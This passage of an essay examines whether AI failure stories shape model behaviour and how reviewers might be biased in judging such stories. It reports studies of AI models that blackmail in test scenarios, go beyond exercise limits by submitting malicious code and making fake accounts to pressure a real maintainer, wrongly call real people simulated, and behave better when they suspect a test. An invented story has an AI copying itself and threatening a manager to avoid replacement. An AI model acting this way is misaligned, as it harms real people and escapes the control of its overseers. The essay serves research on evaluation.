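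In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused such behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models. They considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice at using tools on a task. In an unfamiliar role, the model seemed to treat its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and to act as its original training text suggested an AI would.

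One test of this explanation was to change the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. The coffee calculation doesn't explain this, because an agent gains as much from disabling its off-switch whatever its name is. The difference is good evidence that the model's behaviour depended partly on which character it was playing. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the safety training had not fully worked even for that character.

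Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on new stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on about 14 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour significantly. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

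In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories that described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. The AI in these stories set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm, often in situations as ordinary as an awkward conversation with a user. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the earlier documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

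These results show that stories can change behaviour, even in situations the stories don't mention. They are weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction most likely was the cause, but they never trained a comparable model without it.

Training material other than stories also helped. Training the model on examples where it resisted temptation in scenarios like the tests reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient material was conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, and 3 million tokens of it reduced the rate to about 1 percent. The model wasn't a character in a plot in these conversations,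 so the reasons may have been what helped. A story can include such reasons but doesn't have to.

That could also explain why stories worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Their rewritten classics averaged about 170,000 tokens each, the length of a novel, and the AI was often a minor character. Anthropic's 12,000 stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and concentrated on the AI's decisions. Anthropic's models were also much more capable, so they may have been better at applying a lesson from a quiet story to a dangerous situation. Nobody has yet tried both kinds of story on the same model.

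### Tests that read like stories

In the blackmail scenario, as in *2001*, a machine discovers that someone plans to disconnect it and turns on him. The scenario also includes a guilty secret, which in most stories someone would eventually use. A model that predicts text well may therefore produce blackmail because the scenario was leading up to it, in which case the scenario's writer would be partly responsible for the model's behaviour.

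The scenario was deliberately dramatic. In a remark quoted by Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but screenwriters choose scenes in the same way. A scenario chosen for its effect on an audience can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often models will blackmail people in ordinary use. If one assignment in a million resembled the scenario, a blackmail rate of 65 percent would produce less than one case per million assignments. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such cases outside tests.

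Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and never developed a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues urged scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

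The blackmail tests are open to at least some of this criticism. In a passage that Hou and colleagues reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion or error. The models had written out reasons for what they did, but a villain in a novel also explains his plans. If the models were continuing a story, their reasoning could have been part of it. As the critics had asked, Kutasov and colleagues later compared several explanations, changed one feature of a scenario at a time, and measured how often the model misbehaved.

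Their findings partly support both sides. The model does seem to have been continuing a dramatic story, as a sceptic might have suspected, but a threatening email harms its victim just as much when the sender is playing a part. But the explanation affects what engineers should do about the behaviour and where they should expect it to recur.

### When the people were real

A sceptic could still hope that models misbehave only when they think their surroundings are fictional, and would stop if they knew real people were involved. An accident in July 2026 let researchers examine this. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, with the model's usual restrictions on hacking turned off and its internet connection left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went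 beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. The model had described its targets as "personas" invented for the test, but they were real people.

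In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation without an internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while a simulator produced the responses it would have received. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

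With about four additions, the model's usual answer to these questions became that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the information about who would be hurt didn't change its behaviour. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model attacked only because it mistook real people for characters. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model was continuing a pattern from its training text, since characters in stories also attack people they know to be real. The replay was also a simulation, and the model may have noticed that despite what it read in the summary. But the set-up had little in common with a film about a rebellious machine. Nobody was threatening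 to switch the model off, and attacking the project was a possible way to get the data, so the coffee calculation fits the attack at least as well as imitation of HAL does.

The model's reasons for calling people simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence is almost no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have gone both ways.

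Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than the other models, but other models also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

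The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The investigators suspect this was partly because it recognised more often that it might be in a test. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and a dramatic scenario can make it look more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident shows why this advice is sensible, since the model involved had written that real people were simulated.

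### Would the failures disappear without the stories?

Several readers of Turner's essay doubted that removing stories would help much. One discussed a study that traced a model's output to the training passages that influenced it most. Turner had quoted a passage about HAL, but the reader thought the next most influential passage showed that the model understood self-preservation without help from fiction. Another expected a sufficiently capable AI to discover deception for itself. Turner replied that he worries about whether training makes a model more inclined to deceive, not whether the model eventually learns that deception exists. That distinction is fair, but an agent can also become inclined to deceive without an example to copy, because deception helps with its task.

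The filtered model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues still made the bad choice 31 percent of the time on the article questions. This result is inconclusive, because a small model that had read almost nothing about AI may often have been guessing. No comparable experiment exists for a model capable of carrying out a long task.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the original training text has only a minor influence on a model's behavior compared with post-training. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. The group published the scenario *AI 2027*, so it has some interest in concluding that such scenarios do no damage. The argument is convincing for ordinary conversations, which post-training covers thoroughly, but less so for unfamiliar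 tasks, where Kutasov and colleagues found the same generation of Claude falling back on its earlier training.

Failure stories may make models worse, but Turner added a note to his essay saying that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of other tokens. A reader added that if ordinary human writing can make models dangerous, people have to discuss the danger to avoid it. Writing about misaligned AI would be a mistake only if it were the sole source of danger, and stories like *2001* have already been in circulation for a long time.

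Developers can choose a model's training data without asking anyone to write less about AI failure. But filtering can remove information about how AI systems fail, which a model needs if it is meant to help make other systems safe. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good behaviour also worked better than filtering, although it lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

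## How either bias could be detected

A reviewer who gives the shutdown story a 2 percent chance may be reacting to its resemblance to *2001*, or may have a good reason, such as expecting designers to penalise any agent that touches its off-switch. Either could produce the same number, so Field's survey of experts couldn't distinguish absurdity bias from informed disagreement. High ratings are just as hard to interpret, because a reviewer could arrive at them through the coffee calculation or by remembering HAL.

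Researchers can separate these explanations by changing a story's surface details while keeping its mechanism the same. A judge who is responding to the mechanism should give every version the same rating. The "killer robots" survey changed a label, but it measured opposition to the weapons, not whether people believed a story about them. Nobody appears to have run such a test on complete AI failure stories.

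### One mechanism in two wordings

The shutdown story suits this test because its soundness can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches the agent off before it has the coffee, and the designers have set a penalty for disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone earns 0.90 on average. If the penalty is 0.05, disabling the switch earns 0.95, so a story in which the agent disables it is sound. If the penalty is 0.20, disabling it earns only 0.80, so the same story is unsound. The experimenters would write each story in two ways.

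| Mechanism | Technical wording | Film-like wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | An agent disables its off-switch. The penalty is half the expected loss from a shutdown. | At midnight a robot with an empty cup locks an engineer out of the control room. The penalty is half of what it can expect to lose if she gets in. |
| Unsound | An agent disables its off-switch. The penalty is twice the expected loss from a shutdown. | At midnight a robot with an empty cup locks an engineer out of the control room. The penalty is twice what it can expect to lose if she gets in. |

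The film-like versions can't mention fear or a wish to live, because that would change the mechanism. To check that the mechanism is the same in both versions of a pair, the experimenters could ask other readers to list the causal steps in each. They could then rewrite any pair whose lists differ.

Anyone who does this sum will judge both stories correctly in either wording. Most of the stories would therefore need mechanisms that take more judgment, such as a particular kind of tampering that a monitoring system might or might not notice. Each judge might read 20 stories, half of them sound, and see each in only one wording, chosen by coin toss.

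The experimenters should tell the judges that a coin flip determined the wording. Otherwise a judge could reasonably take lurid wording as a sign of a careless author and lower the rating. Once judges know about the coin flip, the wording has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any influence it has on their ratings is a bias.

Absurdity bias would lead judges to reject more stories, including sound ones, when the wording is film-like. Judges who get their expectations from fiction would accept more stories in that wording, including unsound ones. Someone who merely starts from a low prior would give low ratings in both wordings.

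Experimenters could also detect absorption by asking judges who read the technical version what the agent will do once the coffee is on the table. A judge who expects it to keep resisting has added a survival instinct that was not in the story, probably from a film.

The number of judges needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

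*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.3, which would put the average member of one group above about 62 percent of the other, that is 175 people per group. Each of Field's randomised readings had only about an eighth as many. Testing whether wording affects sound and unsound stories differently takes more people. If each person read a single story, an interaction of 0.3 would require about 350 people for each of the four versions, or 1,400 altogether. Fewer would do if each person judged many stories.

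This experiment would miss a judge who finds the technical version absurd too, since a machine that disables its off-switch may sound like HAL even in dry prose. One remedy is to add a story with the same payoffs but no machine. A builder is paid only on completion, there is a 10 percent chance that the client will cancel, and the builder can avoid the client's calls at a small cost. A judge who believes this story but not the one about the agent may simply find a scheming machine absurd. But the judge may also think that AI systems don't pursue payoffs as builders do, which is a legitimate disagreement about the facts. The comparison would identify people to question further, but it wouldn't establish that they are biased.

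### Stricter or more discerning?

If judges accept fewer stories in the film-like wording, the wording may have made them worse at telling sound stories from unsound ones, or harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations.

Let *H* be the share of sound stories that a judge accepts and *F* the share of unsound ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for discrimination, *d′*, and criterion, *c*:

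*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Discrimination is zero for a judge who accepts sound and unsound stories equally often, and it rises as the judge gets better at telling them apart. A positive criterion means the judge leans towards rejecting stories, and a negative one means the judge leans towards accepting them.

In an invented example, three judges each accept 80 percent of sound stories and 30 percent of unsound ones when the wording is plain. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, each has a discrimination of 1.37 and a criterion of −0.16. Film-like wording affects each judge differently.

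| Judge | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, plain wording | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ann, film-like wording | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| Ben, film-like wording | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| Carla, film-like wording | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.13 |

Ann has absurdity bias and has become stricter. She now rejects 40 percent of the sound stories instead of 20 percent, but she also rejects more of the unsound ones, so she tells the two kinds apart about as well as before. Ben absorbs plots from fiction and has become more lenient. Carla is about as strict as before, but the drama has distracted her from the mechanism, and she can barely tell sound stories from unsound ones.

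Counting correct answers would not reveal Ann's bias. With equal numbers of sound and unsound stories, she judges 75 percent correctly in plain wording and 73.5 percent in film-like wording. Averaging over judges can be just as misleading. In film-like wording, Ann and Ben together accept 75 percent of the sound stories and 29.5 percent of the unsound ones, which is close to their results in plain wording. The experimenters therefore need to calculate the figures separately for each judge. A judge who accepts all ten sound stories has an infinite *z*. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of stories, giving 10.5 out of 11.

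Strictness can be justified. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. A reviewer has good reason to be strict if most failure stories are unsound or if each one takes a month to investigate, but Ann's strictness is a bias because a coin toss caused it.

Radiologists often disagreed about the same X-ray, and researchers traced part of the disagreement to their using different criteria. Instructors then taught radiologists to review all the images leniently, then re-examine the suspicious ones strictly. Reviewers of failure stories could do the same, so that they don't reject a strange story before anyone has examined its mechanism.

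Research on misinformation shows how easily people can mistake general suspicion for the ability to tell true news from false. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are browser games meant to help players recognise false news, and several studies had concluded that they work. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed 13 experiments from these studies, with 17,867 participants. It found that players became more suspicious of both true and false news, and that their ability to tell the two apart improved no more than that of people who had played *Tetris* or no game at all.

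A larger reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, examined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, they also reported no general rise in suspicion. The larger sample makes their result more credible, although one member of the team, Sander van der Linden, had helped run the original studies. Signal detection theory therefore doesn't settle a dispute by itself, because the answer also depends on which experiments and news items are included.

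One of the original studies used true items that were obviously reliable and false ones that were ambiguous, so a general rise in suspicion affected mainly the false items and looked like better discernment. The same would happen with failure stories if the sound ones were obvious and the unsound ones borderline. The proportion of unsound stories also matters, since judges who notice that nearly all of them are unsound will become stricter.

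Even with well-matched stories, Higham and colleagues warn against simply comparing average ratings. Suppose a judge at first accepts 95 percent of sound stories and 60 percent of unsound ones, and later accepts 80 and 30 percent. The judge seems to have become more discerning, because acceptance fell by 30 points for unsound stories and only 15 for sound ones, but *d′*, which measures discrimination, has barely changed, from 1.39 to 1.37.

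Both formulas assume that plausibility varies as much among sound stories as among unsound ones. The experimenters can test this if judges give ratings, say from 1 to 6, instead of answering yes or no. But even with ratings, they can't tell why a criterion has changed. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out, people who seem stricter may be demanding more evidence, or may see less evidence in every item. Ann could be demanding more evidence before she believes a film plot, or she could be failing to notice how good the argument is. Asking her to name the weakest step in each story might help the experimenters tell which.

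*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor to discrimination and overall criterion, the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views. People who judge AI stories also have views about AI, so experimenters would need reassuring stories as well as alarming ones to detect this tendency. For example, "the agent leaves its switch alone because the penalty is twice the expected loss" is sound, and "the agent leaves its switch alone because it can't feel fear" is unsound. An overall criterion would hide the bias of a sceptic who is strict only about alarming stories, or of a safety researcher who is strict only about reassuring ones.

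### Which stories are sound?

To calculate *H* and *F*, someone has to decide which stories are sound. In the coffee model, the payoffs determine which ones are. Some other stories contain a contradiction that anyone can verify, such as the human power plant in *The Matrix*. In both cases, "sound" only means that the outcome follows from the stated conditions. A judge could classify every such story correctly and still be badly wrong about whether real AI systems meet those conditions.

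Researchers could check some stories through experiments on real systems. They could write stories about what a particular model will do in a particular test, collect ratings, and only then run the test. Each story would need many runs. When AISI's exercise went wrong in July 2026, the model exceeded its limits in 9 of 43 runs, so someone who watched only a few could easily have called an accurate story false. This approach works for stories about break-ins and attempts to avoid shutdown, but not for stories about the whole economy or the next thirty years.

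A panel of experts could classify the remaining stories, but the experts may share the bias being studied. If they dislike anything that resembles a film, they will label some sound stories unsound, and judges who dislike the same stories will appear discerning. Showing the panel only the technical versions would help, as would including both sceptics and people who worry about AI. Keeping only the stories on which all the experts agree would make the classification more reliable, but would leave out most of the stories people argue about.

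The wording experiment can detect a bias even when nobody knows the correct answers, though it can't show whether the bias made the judge less accurate. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call agreement with the facts and agreement with the rules of logic and probability the "gold standards" of judgment. When these are unavailable, they suggest checking whether a person judges similar cases alike and different cases differently, which they call the "silver standard". A judge who rates the same mechanism at 40 percent in technical prose and 10 percent in film-like prose fails that standard, whichever figure is closer to the truth.

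### Probabilities that don't add up

Checking whether a person's probabilities are consistent doesn't require knowing the correct answers either. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis is the support a person sees for it, divided by the total support for it and its alternative. Spelling out the cases a description covers, which they call unpacking, usually increases its support.

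Suppose someone sees 2 units of support for "people will lose control of AI" and 8 for "they won't", which gives loss of control a probability of 2/10, or 20 percent. An author then unpacks loss of control into takeover by hacking, takeover by persuasion, and a gradual handover by companies. If this raises its support to 4, the probability becomes 4/12, or 33 percent. A sceptic could instead have unpacked the alternative into slow progress, good engineering and strict regulation. If that raised the alternative's support from 8 to 12, the probability of losing control would be 2/14, or 14 percent. The author's audience would then think loss of control more than twice as likely as the sceptic's audience would, though neither audience received new evidence.

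Researchers could test for this effect by giving some people the short description and others the unpacked one. As with the analysts' forecasts about Poland, a higher figure for the longer description would not show which figure is better. Uneven unpacking within a report is also a warning sign. A report that divides disaster into twelve kinds and groups everything else as "no disaster" will tend to raise its readers' estimates of disaster, and doing the reverse will tend to lower them.

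The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a large effect of this kind among professionals. Consultants often run scenario exercises, in which clients imagine many possible futures in detail, to cure overconfidence. Tetlock tried this on political experts, asking them to imagine ways Canada might break up and ways the Japanese economy might develop. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, and that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent afterwards.

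The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, are usually better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory. Here the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while the hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and were largely unaffected.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of scoffing, since it suggests that people who write or read many AI failure stories will come to overrate them. But it comes from only two topics, and Canada stayed together. If a country in the exercise had broken up, the experts with the inflated probabilities might have looked wise. The same firmness has a drawback when experts look back at history. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow reported a series of studies in which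 experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that events they had already explained had nearly turned out differently.

Probabilities that add up to too much are easy to spot. Suppose a reviewer gives these figures for 2050: people control AI, 60 percent; they have lost control gradually, 35 percent; they lost it suddenly, 30 percent; and AI progress stalled long before, 33 percent. The total is 158 percent, so if the four outcomes exclude each other, at least one figure is too high. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 38, 22, 19 and 21 percent, which add up to 100. But this assumes that reading the stories inflated all four in proportion, and the vivid ones may have risen most. A reviewer who wrote down figures before reading any stories could compare them with the later figures to see which had risen.

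A consistent set of probabilities can still be biased. Someone can give disaster 0 percent and everything else 100 percent, or disaster 99 percent and everything else 1 percent, without making an arithmetic mistake.

### Scoring dismissals and warnings

Researchers can compare people's judgments with events over time. People usually collect a few examples instead, which proves little. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out that people who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, while skeptics list embarrassing failures. Writers on AI do the same when they quote only dismissals that turned out to be wrong, or only predictions of disasters that did not happen by the predicted date.

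A fair test needs a rule that selects statements without regard to what happened. The rule might be to include every prediction about AI that was published in 2023 in certain newspapers, journals and blogs and had a deadline no later than 2026. That would cover both "AI agents will not break into other companies' computers by 2026" and "AI will cause a mass-casualty attack by 2026". Someone who hasn't looked up the outcomes should pick out the statements and decide what would make each one true.

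Scorers should use people's original statements, not what they later say they thought. According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they really had. Foxes were less prone to this than hedgehogs. A sceptic may remember always saying that agents could break out of tests, and an alarmed researcher whose predicted date has passed may remember calling it only a possibility.

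The forecasting tournaments described in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* avoided these problems by using questions with definite answers, such as who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. Their forecasts were graded with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

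Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule picks out ten dismissals, each giving an event a 5 percent chance, and ten warnings, each giving an event a 60 percent chance. Two of the dismissed events happen, and three of the events in the warnings do. The dismissals score 0.365 on average and the warnings 0.60, where lower is better, so the warnings did worse than a forecaster who always said 50 percent. But part of the gap may come from differences in how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knew only how often each kind of event happened would have said 20 percent for the dismissed events, scoring 0.32, and 30 percent for the others, scoring 0.42. The dismissals scored 0.045 worse than that and the warnings 0.18 worse, because both groups were overconfident and the warners were more so.

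Scoring rules differ in how harshly they penalize a confident dismissal that turns out to be wrong. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim 1 percent scores worse than someone who gives every claim 50 percent once about 15 percent of the claims come true. Under the Brier score, the threshold is about 26 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

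People can score badly for reasons other than bias. To detect bias, researchers could separate dismissals that only called a claim science fiction from those that named a step the critic thought wouldn't work. If the claims dismissed as science fiction came true more often, that would suggest that resemblance to science fiction was a poor reason to dismiss them. Researchers could likewise separate warnings based on an experiment or a calculation from those based on a fictional plot.

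Predictions about the steps leading up to extinction can be scored, even though predictions of extinction itself can't. Nobody would survive to score a correct one, and each year of survival is only weak evidence against a prediction for 2100. *AI 2027* describes many intermediate events with dates, and people who dismiss such scenarios could say which of those events they expect not to happen.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. AI experts may likewise forecast some parts of a failure story better than other people do, such as what models will be able to do, but not others,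 such as how governments will respond. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on bets agreed in advance, which would make it harder for either side to explain away a bad result.

### Simulating the technology

Some steps in a failure story depend on how people would behave, which researchers can observe now. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue in *The Science Fiction Science Method* for experiments that put participants into controlled simulations of a technology that does not yet exist. In some studies, a hidden person has played a chatbot or robot boss that no one could yet build. Others have used virtual reality to place people in a driverless car that has to choose whom to hit.

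In the shutdown story, people hesitate to switch the system off. To test that step, an experimenter could have volunteers supervise an assistant that asks for ten more minutes to finish its work, and then tell them to switch it off. If most of them wait, there would be evidence other than a film that people hesitate. The experiment would not show whether a real system would ask for more time, because the experimenter scripted the request.

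Rahwan and colleagues list three threats to this kind of research. Participants may not react as future users will, the real technology may turn out differently from the simulated one, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. They illustrate the danger with surveys from about twenty years ago on how people would feel about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. The technology did not develop in that direction. In one of their example questions, people had to choose whether it was more important to avoid tiny surveillance devices or "the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanosized robots". The answers are real data about people's reactions to an invented event.

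Participants can also introduce fiction, since some will fill the gaps in a thin description of a technology with science fiction they know. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend supplying as much context as possible. That makes the answers more uniform, but more of the scenario then comes from the experimenters, and participants may play along with what the experimenters seem to expect. A researcher who built the simulation from the plot of *Ex Machina* could produce precise figures about a situation that will never occur. Rahwan and colleagues warn that such numbers can give a false sense of precision.

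They advise researchers to choose technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, with moderate effects that appear quickly, and to divide AI into narrower applications instead of simulating changes to a whole civilisation. By that standard, the method could be used to test whether a biologist would accept anonymous work from an AI client or whether an office would notice an assistant exceeding its permissions, but not to test a complete extinction story. The method measures human reactions, so it can't replace tests of AI systems, and evaluating a failure story usually requires both kinds of evidence.

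### Reviewing a single story

A reviewer with only one story and a few hours can't run any of these experiments, but can borrow ideas from them. In one invented story, a company's scheduling system called Iris reads in an email that a newer system will replace it on Monday. Terrified of dying, Iris copies itself to a rented server over the weekend and threatens to expose the manager's secrets.

One way to check for either bias is to restate the story without characters. A system has an unfinished task and can send email and make payments. Replacement would stop it from doing the task. Copying itself or deterring the manager would make the task more likely to get done, and nothing in its training discourages either. Without Iris's terror, it is easier to see that the story is missing a step. If the newer system will finish the same task, the old one's staying does not make the task more likely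 to get done. The story needs a further condition, such as the newer system having a different goal. Nobody has tested whether this kind of restatement improves people's judgments of failure stories. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which removing human-like wording from texts about AI made little difference to readers' opinions. If restating helps, it is probably because the reviewer has to look for the causal steps, not because the words are plainer.

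**A reviewer can mark where each detail came from.** The threat resembles Anthropic's blackmail tests, which are evidence that models can do such things in a scenario written to be dramatic. The terror comes from films. The writer added the weekend to give Iris some time alone, and guessed at the rented server. This method is also untested, but there is reason to think a general warning would fail. In Marsh and Fazio's experiments, telling readers that stories contained errors did not stop them from relying on those errors. Going through the details one at a time might work better, because the reviewer can't agree with the warning and then ignore it.

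A reviewer could **rate the core of the story before its details**. The core is that a system takes unauthorised action to avoid being replaced. Giving the core 20 percent and the complete story 30 percent is the conjunction fallacy, whichever is rated first. There is better evidence for this method. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some volunteers learned to think through scenarios while making sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent, and others learned probabilistic reasoning. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training, which took less than an hour a year, a rare exception. The volunteers forecast world events, not AI disasters. They also learned several things at once, so it is unclear how much the adding-up rule contributed.

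Reviewers who write down in advance what evidence would change their rating, and by how much, can expose a tendency to ignore evidence, whether alarming or reassuring. For example, a reviewer might decide that a model avoiding replacement when its task is unfinished, but not when it is done, would be 8 times as likely if the story's mechanism is real as if it is not. If that result arrives, a rating of 20 percent should rise to 67 percent. A reviewer who moves only to 30 percent has gone about a fifth of the way. Tetlock made a similar comparison with political experts, whom he divided into foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. When events surprised them, foxes moved about 59 percent of the distance that their own earlier statements required and hedgehogs about 19 percent, and hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Researchers have not tested whether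 written commitments lead to more accurate ratings of AI failure stories.
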